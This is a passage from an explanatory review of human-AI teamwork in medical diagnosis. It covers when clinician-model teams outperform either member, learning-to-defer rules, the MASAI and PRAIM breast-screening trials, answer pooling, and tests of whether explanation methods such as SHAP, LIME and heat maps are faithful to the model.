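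The counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures were still correcting the model. They kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when its advice was wrong, a higher share than in two of the three successes. But they were bad at accepting good advice. In the MRI study, they rejected right advice 238 times and adopted wrong advice 21 times. The corresponding figures were 102 and 12 for heart tracings, 649 and 75 for bleeding, and 350 and 61 for small-bowel inflammation. Even if the clinicians had never followed wrong advice, the team would still have done worse than the model in three of the four studies, and only slightly better in the one on small-bowel inflammation.

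The condition that 101 must exceed 010 can fail because people rarely catch the model's errors or because they overrule it too often when it is right. In these studies, people overruled the model too much, although Campagner and colleagues' name for the condition, Human Correction, suggests that they corrected it too little. An interface that made clinicians more sceptical of the model would probably have made these four teams worse.

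A strong model can make synergy harder, mostly for an arithmetic reason. As the model improves, it makes fewer errors that the person can correct, so the person can reject less of its good advice before the team stops outperforming the model. Cases that only the clinician judged correctly made up 9% to 14% of the total in the four failures and 14% to 17% in the successes.

These seven studies can't settle the matter. All of them asked for the clinician's answer first, which may have made people reluctant to change it. All four failures and one of the successes used simulated advice, and clinicians may treat a simulated system differently from a tool they know. The counts also don't show how the same clinicians would have behaved with a weaker model. Separating the reasons people reject good advice will take experiments designed for that purpose.

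### Why a fixed rule can't guarantee a win

A fixed formula that combines the two answers without human judgement, such as averaging the two probabilities or trusting whoever is more confident, can make the team less accurate than either member alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for yes-or-no questions, assuming that both members are perfectly calibrated and the formula uses only their two probabilities. The only formulas that guarantee the team never does worse than its less accurate member always follow the same member, except when the other is completely certain.

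A small example shows how averaging can go wrong. A radiologist and a model each give the probability of cancer on 15 scans. Both give 90% on nine scans, all of which show cancer. Both give 40% on four scans, two of which show cancer. Neither of the remaining two scans shows cancer. On one, the radiologist gives 90% and the model gives 40%. On the other, the radiologist gives 40% and the model gives 90%.

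Both are perfectly calibrated, because nine of the ten scans that each rated at 90% show cancer, as do two of the five that each rated at 40%. If they treat any rating above 50% as cancer, each is right on 12 of the 15 scans. Trusting whoever is more confident gives the wrong answer on the two scans where they disagree, so it is right on only 11. Averaging their ratings gives 65% on those two scans, so it is also right on 11.

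When the radiologist is 90% confident, she is right nine times out of ten overall, but that rate doesn't hold when the model disagrees with her. Calibration describes each member separately, but the team needs to know how often each is right given what the other thinks. The problem disappears only when a member is certain, because a calibrated member who gives 0% or 100% is always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest putting one member in charge and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

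The theorem only rules out a guarantee across all sets of cases, so synergy is still possible. Averaging works well on many sets. A hospital that has recorded its radiologist's judgements, the model's advice and the outcomes can learn when to trust the radiologist and when to trust the model. The theorem also doesn't cover a radiologist who notices a surgical scar, because she is using information beyond the two probabilities.

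In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) consider how much weight a person gives to a model's advice. They divide cases into kinds, such as early and advanced disease, and assume that the team's average error on each kind lies between the person's and the model's. Under this assumption, the team can't do better than both members if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It also can't if the person gives the advice the same weight everywhere, because the team's overall error is then a weighted average of the two members' errors.

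In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5. On average, doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the model by 0.5. Half the patients are of type 1 and half are of type 2. Doctors give their own judgement 25% of the weight for type 1 patients and 75% for type 2, and give the model the rest.

| | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | Model's error (type 1, type 2) | Team's average error |
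|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Very different strengths | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.45 |

The doctors use the advice in the same way in both rows, and the members' average errors don't change. The team beats the model's 0.5 only when the two have very different strengths. In general, Donahue and colleagues show that a team with a stronger model achieves synergy exactly when

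(H − M) × average weight on the person < Cov(weight on the person, model's relative weakness)

H and M are the average errors of the person and the model. The model's relative weakness on a kind of case is its error there minus its average error, minus the same difference for the person. Cov is the covariance, which is large when the person relies on their own judgement mainly where the model is relatively weak. In the second row, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the gain over the model.

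An average can hide patients who do no better with the team than with the doctor alone. If the team did better than the doctor on every kind of patient, the model would have to be better on every kind too, and synergy would be impossible. So a team with synergy leaves at least one kind of patient no better off. In the second row, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. A hospital should find out which patients do not benefit from the team.

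This result depends on the assumption that the team's error lies between its members' errors. It doesn't cover cases where a doctor rejects the model's suggestion but is prompted by it to think of a better diagnosis than either had at the start.

### Errors in common

If two members tend to be wrong on the same cases, they disagree less often and have less to gain from each other. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, only the first is right in 16% of cases, and only the second in another 16%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, each of these shares falls to about 3%.

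In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member once the correlation between the members exceeds a threshold. They assume that confidence comes from evidence with a bell-shaped distribution, and they exclude discussions in which the members reach a new answer. They tested the claim on 4,000 pairs of people and image-recognition models. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Pairs gained more when one member's confidence was a much better guide to its own accuracy than the other's.

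The general finding is plausible, but the threshold is not ready for practical use. Guo and colleagues give a simple formula, in which the threshold roughly equals the members' accuracy, but it holds only for members who are barely better than chance, and they apply it to radiologists who are right 75% of the time. They also write that more accurate members need a lower correlation, although in their formula the threshold rises with accuracy.

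Low correlation between people's errors and the model's is not enough for the team to win. In the knee MRI study, the correlation for radiologists was only 0.04, and the team lost to the model. In the colorectal study, the correlation for endoscopists was 0.36, and the team won. The radiologists had more to gain than the endoscopists but achieved almost none of that gain. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which the doctor and model both do worse on the same type of patient but still achieve synergy, because the doctor's results vary much more than the model's.

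Correlation matters more if nobody knows how good the model is, which is common when a hospital has just bought it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person in this position can be sure of gaining from the advice. They compare the team with the person alone, so their result is about augmentation. If the person knows how accurate the model is, any new information in its output can help. If not, the person can be sure of a gain when the model's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from their own, as long as its output has some minimum connection with the truth. When the errors tend to go the same way, a gain is guaranteed only if

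γ < δ × v

where γ is the largest shared error that the person considers possible, δ is the weakest connection between the model's output and the truth that they consider possible, and v is the share of the variation in their own judgements that is noise. An expert with little noise has a small v, so even a slight tendency to share the model's errors removes the guarantee.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and GPT-5 models were correlated, at 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. When they prompted the model to reason differently from people, the correlation became negative for only one combination of prompt and task. In that case, combining the human and model predictions reduced the squared error by about 6%. Their mathematics assumes that the person wants a guarantee. Someone willing to take a chance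 on a model that is probably good could gain more, but could also lose.

### Synergy as evidence

Synergy is measured on past cases with known answers, but a patient whose scan the team has just read wants to know whether to believe this result. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, link past performance to the new result through reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They treat the radiologist, the model and the procedure for combining them as a single process. If the team has repeatedly done better than either member alone, the patient has some reason to think that the process is reliable.

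Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A radiologist who always followed a perfect model would give perfect results, even though no team can beat that model. Two members who are right 55% and 58% of the time could form a team that is right 62% of the time, but patients should not trust that team despite its synergy. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want evidence of synergy alongside other evidence, such as results for separate groups of patients, tests after the model is updated, and proof that users have had training.

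They also think that researchers should report how large the gain is and how much time and effort it took. In the ulcerative colitis study, the team scored 1.6 points higher than clinicians alone, and more than half of that gain came from cases where clinicians changed an answer that the model had agreed with. For a gain that small, a hospital might do better to give its clinicians time to recheck their answers.

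## Dividing the work between person and model

In the seven clinical studies above, clinicians answered first and then saw the model's advice. A hospital could instead show the advice earlier, have the model read scans independently, or let it remove some scans from the radiologist's list. Each arrangement takes a different amount of the radiologist's time and can lead to different mistakes.

### Who goes first

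When the person goes first, as in those studies, the hospital gets the record it needs to count the eight patterns. This takes longer, because she works through every case in full and then considers a second opinion. She may also stick to her first answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases after seeing the AI's advice, depending on the physician. They sometimes gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

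When the model's advice comes first, a person reads it before forming her own answer. This can be quicker, but it makes anchoring more likely, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. It also leaves no record of what she would have decided alone. Showing the case and the advice together has the same drawback, although Liu and colleagues found larger gains from it than from showing the advice afterwards.

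Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the first two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In one group, physicians pasted in the case and read the model's answer before writing their own. In the other, they first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case with their answers and revised them after reading the model's reply. The model also compared the two opinions and criticized each diagnosis.

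Physicians scored 85% when the model gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second. The second-opinion group had scored 75% with conventional resources alone, before they saw the model's reply. The 3-point difference between first and second opinion could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The model alone scored 87% in the main analysis and 90% in the paper's abstract, so neither order produced synergy.

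Both groups did much better than the physicians in Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, who scored 76% with an ordinary version of GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions they gave the model. They may be right, but about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

The order affected the model's answers as well as the physicians'. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for overlap between the two lists of diagnoses. When the model had received the physician's answers, all three of her diagnoses appeared in its list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had answered without them, even though it had been told to ignore her answers. Part of the "second opinion" was therefore her own opinion repeated, and its agreement would give her false confidence. A hospital can avoid this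 by running the model on the case alone and giving it her answer only afterwards, to compare the two.

### The model as an independent reader

In European breast screening, two radiologists already read each mammogram, and a consensus meeting settles the doubtful ones. A model can replace one radiologist or join as a third reader. Each reader gives an answer before seeing the others', so there is no anchoring at that stage.

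The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study compared three ways of using a model with the usual reading by two radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist and the model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. AuntMinnie reported that the model alone performed on a par with two radiologists. In the third arrangement, the model was a third reader, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement as better than reading by two radiologists alone.

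Replacing one radiologist with the model saves one reading per woman, while adding the model as a third reader saves none and sends more cases to the meeting. Both versions are weakest at the meeting, where the readers no longer judge independently and the radiologists can still dismiss a correct flag that only the model raised.

### Sorting cases

In all of these arrangements a person looks at every case. With deferral, the model decides some cases and passes the rest on, so the question becomes which ones to pass. Madras and colleagues set out a framework for learning this from data in 2018. For each case, let r be 0 if the model keeps it and 1 if the model passes it on. The aim is to minimise the average, over all cases, of

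(1 − r) × [model is wrong] + r × ([person is wrong] + β)

A bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The first term is the model's loss on the cases it keeps, and the second is the person's loss on the cases it passes on. The charge β, which *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes in a more general version, is the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. The best rule follows directly, because the choice for each case affects only that case's term. The model should pass a case on when

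Pr(person wrong on this case) + β < Pr(model wrong on this case)

A simpler, older rule gives the person every case in which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that this rule assumes every deferral carries the same loss, which would be true if the radiologist were equally good at all scans. Suppose instead that a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds and a perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence on each kind equals its accuracy.

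| Kind of scan | Number | Model right | Radiologist right | Model's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 98% | 94% | 12 | 36 |
| Scarred | 200 | 90% | 99% | 20 | 2 |
| Faint | 200 | 80% | 75% | 40 | 50 |

The model alone makes 72 errors, and the radiologist alone makes 88. If the model passes her the scans on which its confidence is below 85%, she gets only the faint ones, which she reads even less well than the model does, and errors rise to 82. A threshold of 95% gives her both the faint and the scarred scans, and errors fall to 64. The best policy is to give her only the scarred scans, where she knows about the old surgery, which results in 54 errors. No confidence threshold can produce this policy, because the model is less confident on faint scans than on scarred ones, so any threshold that passes her the scarred scans also passes her the faint ones.

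Passing her a scarred scan lowers the chance of an error by 9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile as long as the time she spends reading it is worth less than avoiding 0.09 of an error.

Training a model to follow this rule takes some care, because counts of right and wrong answers jump from 0 to 1 and give the training process no gradual slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag added "pass" to the model's list of possible answers, so that a single classifier learns both to answer and to defer. If q is the share of its total score that the classifier gives to each option, the loss on a case is

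−log q(true answer) − [person is right] × log q(pass)

Let P be the probability that the person is right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, q(pass) approaches P / (1 + P), and the share for each answer approaches that answer's probability divided by (1 + P). On a scarred scan, "pass" gets 0.99 / 1.99, or 0.50, and the model's best answer gets 0.90 / 1.99, or 0.45, so the model passes the scan to the person. On a faint scan the shares are 0.43 and 0.46, so the model answers. The rule requires the same decisions when β is zero. A surrogate with this property is called consistent, and the 2018 framework did not have one.

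The guarantee is weaker for real models, which have limited capacity. Ideally, a model that will never decide scarred scans should use its capacity on the others. Mozannar and Sontag's method has a setting that encourages this by giving less weight to cases the person gets right. However, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) note in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the method loses consistency when this setting is used. Later work has looked for losses that still work with limited models, and has extended deferral so that the model can choose among several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews both.

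A hospital that wants to use the method needs its radiologists' own answers on many past scans, which few hospitals collect. It also has to assume that the radiologists will read scans as well after their work changes as they did before. A radiologist who used to see mostly clear scans and now sees only scarred ones may become more tired or quicker to suspect cancer, which would make the estimate of P out of date.

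### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The strongest real-world evidence on sorting comes from mammography, where the two largest studies sorted scans by the model's score alone, without estimating which scans radiologists read well. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to reveal the program's marks on suspicious spots only at the end of their own reading, and to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless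 the finding was an obvious false alarm. Because MASAI combined sorting with advice before and after the reading, it can't show how much each part contributed.

Radiologists detected 338 cancers from 1,110 recalls in the AI-supported group and 262 from 1,027 in the control group. The AI-supported group therefore had 76 more cancers detected and 83 more recalls, with almost no change in false alarms. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI-supported group and 109,692 in the control group, a 44.2% reduction. Their hours probably fell by less, because the program removed second readings mostly from easy examinations.

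*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that come to light before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

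The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but the rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 versus 93). Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of cancers in the two groups, so most of the other 65 probably had counterparts in the control group that did not come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case they were treated needlessly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

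The German PRAIM study (Eisemann and colleagues) was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, and 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist only after she had judged the images clear. The software gave no prediction for the rest.

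The table gives rates per 1,000 women, except in the last row. The PRAIM rates are adjusted estimates.

| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| In situ cancers (still confined to the ducts) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

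The adjustment matters a lot in PRAIM. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying difficult images. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for who read each examination and how the software had classified it, and various checks gave similar results. Even so, the German figures depend on a statistical model in a way the Swedish ones don't. More than half of the extra German cancers were in situ, the type that raises the most concern about overdiagnosis.

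The safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 examinations that they had judged clear. They changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations tagged "normal" to a consensus meeting, and 20 of those women had cancer. They took an average of 39 seconds to read a tagged examination and 67 seconds to read the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would have remained 16.7% above the rate without AI. Radiologists did read those examinations in the study, so this estimate would need testing in a trial before a screening programme relied on it.

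Both studies compare radiologists who had the model with radiologists who didn't, so they are evidence of augmentation. Neither tested the software alone.

### Pooling independent answers

An organisation can also collect answers from people and models separately and combine them by formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. Software then translated every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same thing.

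Each diagnosis on a list scores 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of whoever made the list, and scores for the same diagnosis are added together. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, and a model with a weight of 1.5 lists pericarditis and then pulmonary embolism. Pulmonary embolism scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, pericarditis 1.5 and pneumonia 0.5. The physician's first choice wins, although the model has more weight, because the model listed it too.

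Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models combined did better than 85% of physicians. But adding one physician improved every model's results. A physician had listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a model left it out. Physicians and models also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their answers reinforced correct diagnoses more than wrong ones.

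These gains came from a simulation in which no physician saw the pooled list or treated a patient. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller improvements in a clinic. The models are now old, and the best of them gained least from a physician's help, so current models might gain even less.

Pooling takes more work than showing advice because several people have to assess the same case. In a less demanding version, which Zöller and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, a second physician assesses the case only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. Someone also has to be responsible for the result. Zöller and colleagues suggest giving the pooled list to the treating physician as a recommendation, but this would bring back the problems of anchoring and rejected advice.

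### Letting people decide when to hand over

In deferral, the model chooses which cases to pass to a person, but a person can also choose which cases to leave to the model before seeing its answer. Researchers have rarely studied this choice alongside the more familiar choice of whether to accept the model's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both in a quiz tournament with 16 AI systems and 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one type of question, any player or AI could interrupt to answer, and a wrong interruption lost points and shut out the whole team. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game, so they had to decide whether to trust it without knowing what it would say.

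Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates at times than they would have by leaving them always on. But the teams' timing was poor. Of 387 decisions, 9% came at the best moment, 73% came later, and 18% came earlier, by an average of about ten questions in a game of twenty. This standard is harsh because it uses questions the players had not yet heard. Teams muted the systems more on subjects where they were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them on for literature and military history. Gor and colleagues recommend letting users switch a model on or off by topic, which would have helped with the scarred scans in the earlier example.

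In the other type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to pick would have scored 77.6%, so there was synergy. The organisers had written the questions so that people and AI would have different weaknesses, which makes it easier for a team to do better than people or AI alone than it would be in most workplaces.

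### Splitting a task into parts

A person and a model can also divide the work on a single case. Researchers have rarely tested this, but arithmetic suggests it could help. Suppose diagnosing a cancer takes two steps, finding the suspicious spot and judging it correctly. A radiologist finds 80% of cancers and judges 95% of those correctly, so she diagnoses 76% of all cancers. A model finds 95% and judges 85% of those correctly, so it diagnoses 81%. If the model finds the spots and the radiologist judges them as accurately as she judges her own, together they diagnose 90%.

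She will probably be less accurate on the spots that only the model finds, because they are likely to be the subtle ones. If she judges only 70% of them correctly, and the model also finds every spot she could have found herself, the team correctly diagnoses 86.5% of all spots, which is still better than either alone. But if the model misses a spot and she has stopped searching, nobody will find it.

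Colonoscopy comes close to this division. Software marks possible polyps on the live video, and the doctor decides what to do about them while continuing to search. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

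Before splitting a task this way, an organisation should score the person and the model separately on each step, and also score how well the person judges the model's findings. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, and only follow-up of those women will show how many rejections were mistakes.

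## Choosing an explanation and checking that it is true of the model

However a hospital divides the work, the radiologist will sometimes have to decide whether to believe an output she didn't expect. She may want to know how often the model is right at this level of confidence, which part of the scan raised the score, or what would have changed the result. These questions need different explanations, and a good answer to one can mislead someone who is asking another. She also needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning true of the model.

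### What a system can show

The simplest addition is a confidence figure. Even if it is well calibrated, it doesn't include a reason that she could check against what she knows about the patient.

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. Examples include a risk score that adds two points for age over 65 and one for diabetes, and a short decision tree that sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression is also readable because it gives each input a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability. Nobody can read a neural network with millions of weights this way, so developers run a separate procedure on the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation.

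Feature attributions give each input a number for how much it raised or lowered one prediction. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give the example of a patient whose predicted risk of heart disease was 19 percentage points below the average. The type of chest pain lowered the risk by 15 points, a feature of the patient's heart tracing raised it by 14, and other inputs accounted for the rest. For a general question, such as how predicted risk changes with age, they recommend a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction across all patients as one input varies.

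A heat map shows how much each part of an image influences the model's score, as attributions do for each item in a list of facts. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM applies the same idea to a late layer of the network, where each position covers a patch of the image, so its heat maps show smooth blobs.

A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the result, as in "the model would have approved this loan if the income were £3,000 higher". Developers find counterfactuals by running the model on altered copies of the case. They can also fit a small decision tree to the model's outputs on such copies and read a rule off the branch that the case follows. A system can also retrieve the most similar past cases and show how they turned out.

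### A Shapley value by hand

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the patient's inputs as the members, and the difference between the model's output for this patient and a baseline as the winnings.

Suppose a model gives a 10% risk of pneumonia to someone with neither fever nor cough, 30% to someone with only fever, 20% to someone with only cough, and 60% to someone with both. For a patient with both, we can add the two signs one at a time, in each possible order, and see how much the risk rises each time.

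| Order | Points that fever adds | Points that cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Cough, then fever | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Fever gets 30 points and cough gets 20, which add up to the 50-point gap between 60% and 10%. Fever alone would add only 20 points, and cough alone only 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally.

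Calculating exact Shapley values for n inputs requires the model's output for 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, therefore uses a sample of the combinations. Most models can't run with an input missing, so KernelSHAP fills each gap with values from a background set of real cases.

An operator can conclude from the numbers that the model's figure is 50 points higher for this patient than for someone with neither sign, and that fever accounts for more of the gap than cough. Without the fever, the figure would drop by 40 points, to 20%, and not just by the 30 points attributed to fever, because the added effect of having both signs would disappear too. Fever also has no fixed value in this model, since a patient with fever and no cough gets only 20 points for it.

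The credits also depend on the baseline. In a clinic where the typical patient has a fever but no cough, a sensible baseline would be 30%. The same patient's fever would then get 0 points and the cough 30. Both sets of numbers are right, so the operator needs the display to show which baseline was used.

Above all, the numbers don't show what would happen if she treated the fever. Paracetamol would lower the patient's temperature, and the model's figure would fall to 20%, but the patient would still have the infection that caused the fever. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a risk model that learned that patients with asthma had fewer complications. They had fewer because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A faithful attribution for that model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor who took this as a fact about asthma might send home people who need that care.

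Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an input can get credit even when it has no association with the outcome. For example, if a laboratory machine adds a random error to each blood result and logs the error, a good model will subtract the logged error from the result. The logged error then gets a lot of credit, although it is unrelated to disease.

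LIME, the other widely used attribution method, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the fever example, if LIME gave no weight to the copy with neither sign, it would give fever 40 points and cough 30. Each number is how far the prediction would drop if that sign were removed and the other kept. They add up to 70, more than the whole gap of 50, so an operator would be wrong to read them as shares of the prediction.

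### Deleting what the explanation marks as important

A heat map that highlights the tumour will naturally seem right to a radiologist because it matches her own reasoning, but the model may have produced its label some other way. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that relied on features of X-rays that differed between hospitals and were unrelated to the disease. A faithful heat map would have exposed the problem by looking wrong to a radiologist, but she would have found a map centred on the lungs reassuring.

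The most common test, deletion, removes inputs from the case, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how fast the model's output falls. In the fever example, removing fever and then cough takes the risk from 60% to 20% to 10%. Removing cough first takes it from 60% to 30% to 10%. The score is the average height of the curve through these values, which is 27.5 if fever goes first and 32.5 if cough does. A lower score is better, so an explanation that ranks fever above cough does better on this test. An insertion test starts with no inputs and adds them back in the same order, and a higher score is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which would give 5 for fever first and −5 for cough first.

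These scores depend only on the ranking. An explanation that gave fever 49 points and cough 1 would score as well as the correct one. Another weak check, described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is whether the credits add up to the prediction. Some methods guarantee this by construction, so passing the check is not evidence that their explanations are faithful.

With images, the result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heat-map methods on a network that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign or malignant, and deleted patches of the scan in four ways. The table gives deletion scores for three of the methods and for patches removed in random order. Lower scores are better.

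| What replaced the patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (the network skips the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When testers covered patches in black, the heat maps did hardly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the altered scans looked so unlike the training data that the network's confidence collapsed no matter which patches the testers covered. They prefer the method in the last row, which leaves patches out of the network's calculation instead of painting over them. With that method, the gap between the heat maps and random order was large.

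They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures support a weaker claim, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led in every row and were never more than 0.01 apart. The choice of replacement had more effect on whether the methods beat chance at all. A hospital that asks a supplier for a deletion score should therefore also ask for the random-order score, with both computed using at least two kinds of replacement.

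In a malignant example from the same experiment, all the maps designed to explain a particular label highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' scores differed a lot. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three labels, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from chance. Some heat maps, including those that display a network's raw attention, are not tied to any label, so a radiologist can't use them to find out why the model answered "malignant" rather than "benign".

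### Randomising the model

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

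When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, barely changed. They compared these two methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model. Looking at a map was a poor way to tell whether it depended on the model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised much of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

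*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed that evaluation, arguing that the choice of tasks could explain part of the result. For instance, if a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, whatever the model's weights.

Researchers still use the test, with mixed results. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that maps from the SEAMS method shared only about 4% of their highlighted area with maps from a randomised network. According to *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from another method, SplitLRP, kept almost exactly the same ranking of pixels after the last three layers were randomised. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map scored 0.96 out of 1 on a common similarity measure after randomisation, which looks like a failure. But the most important tenth of its patches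 overlapped with the original by only 11%, about what chance would produce.

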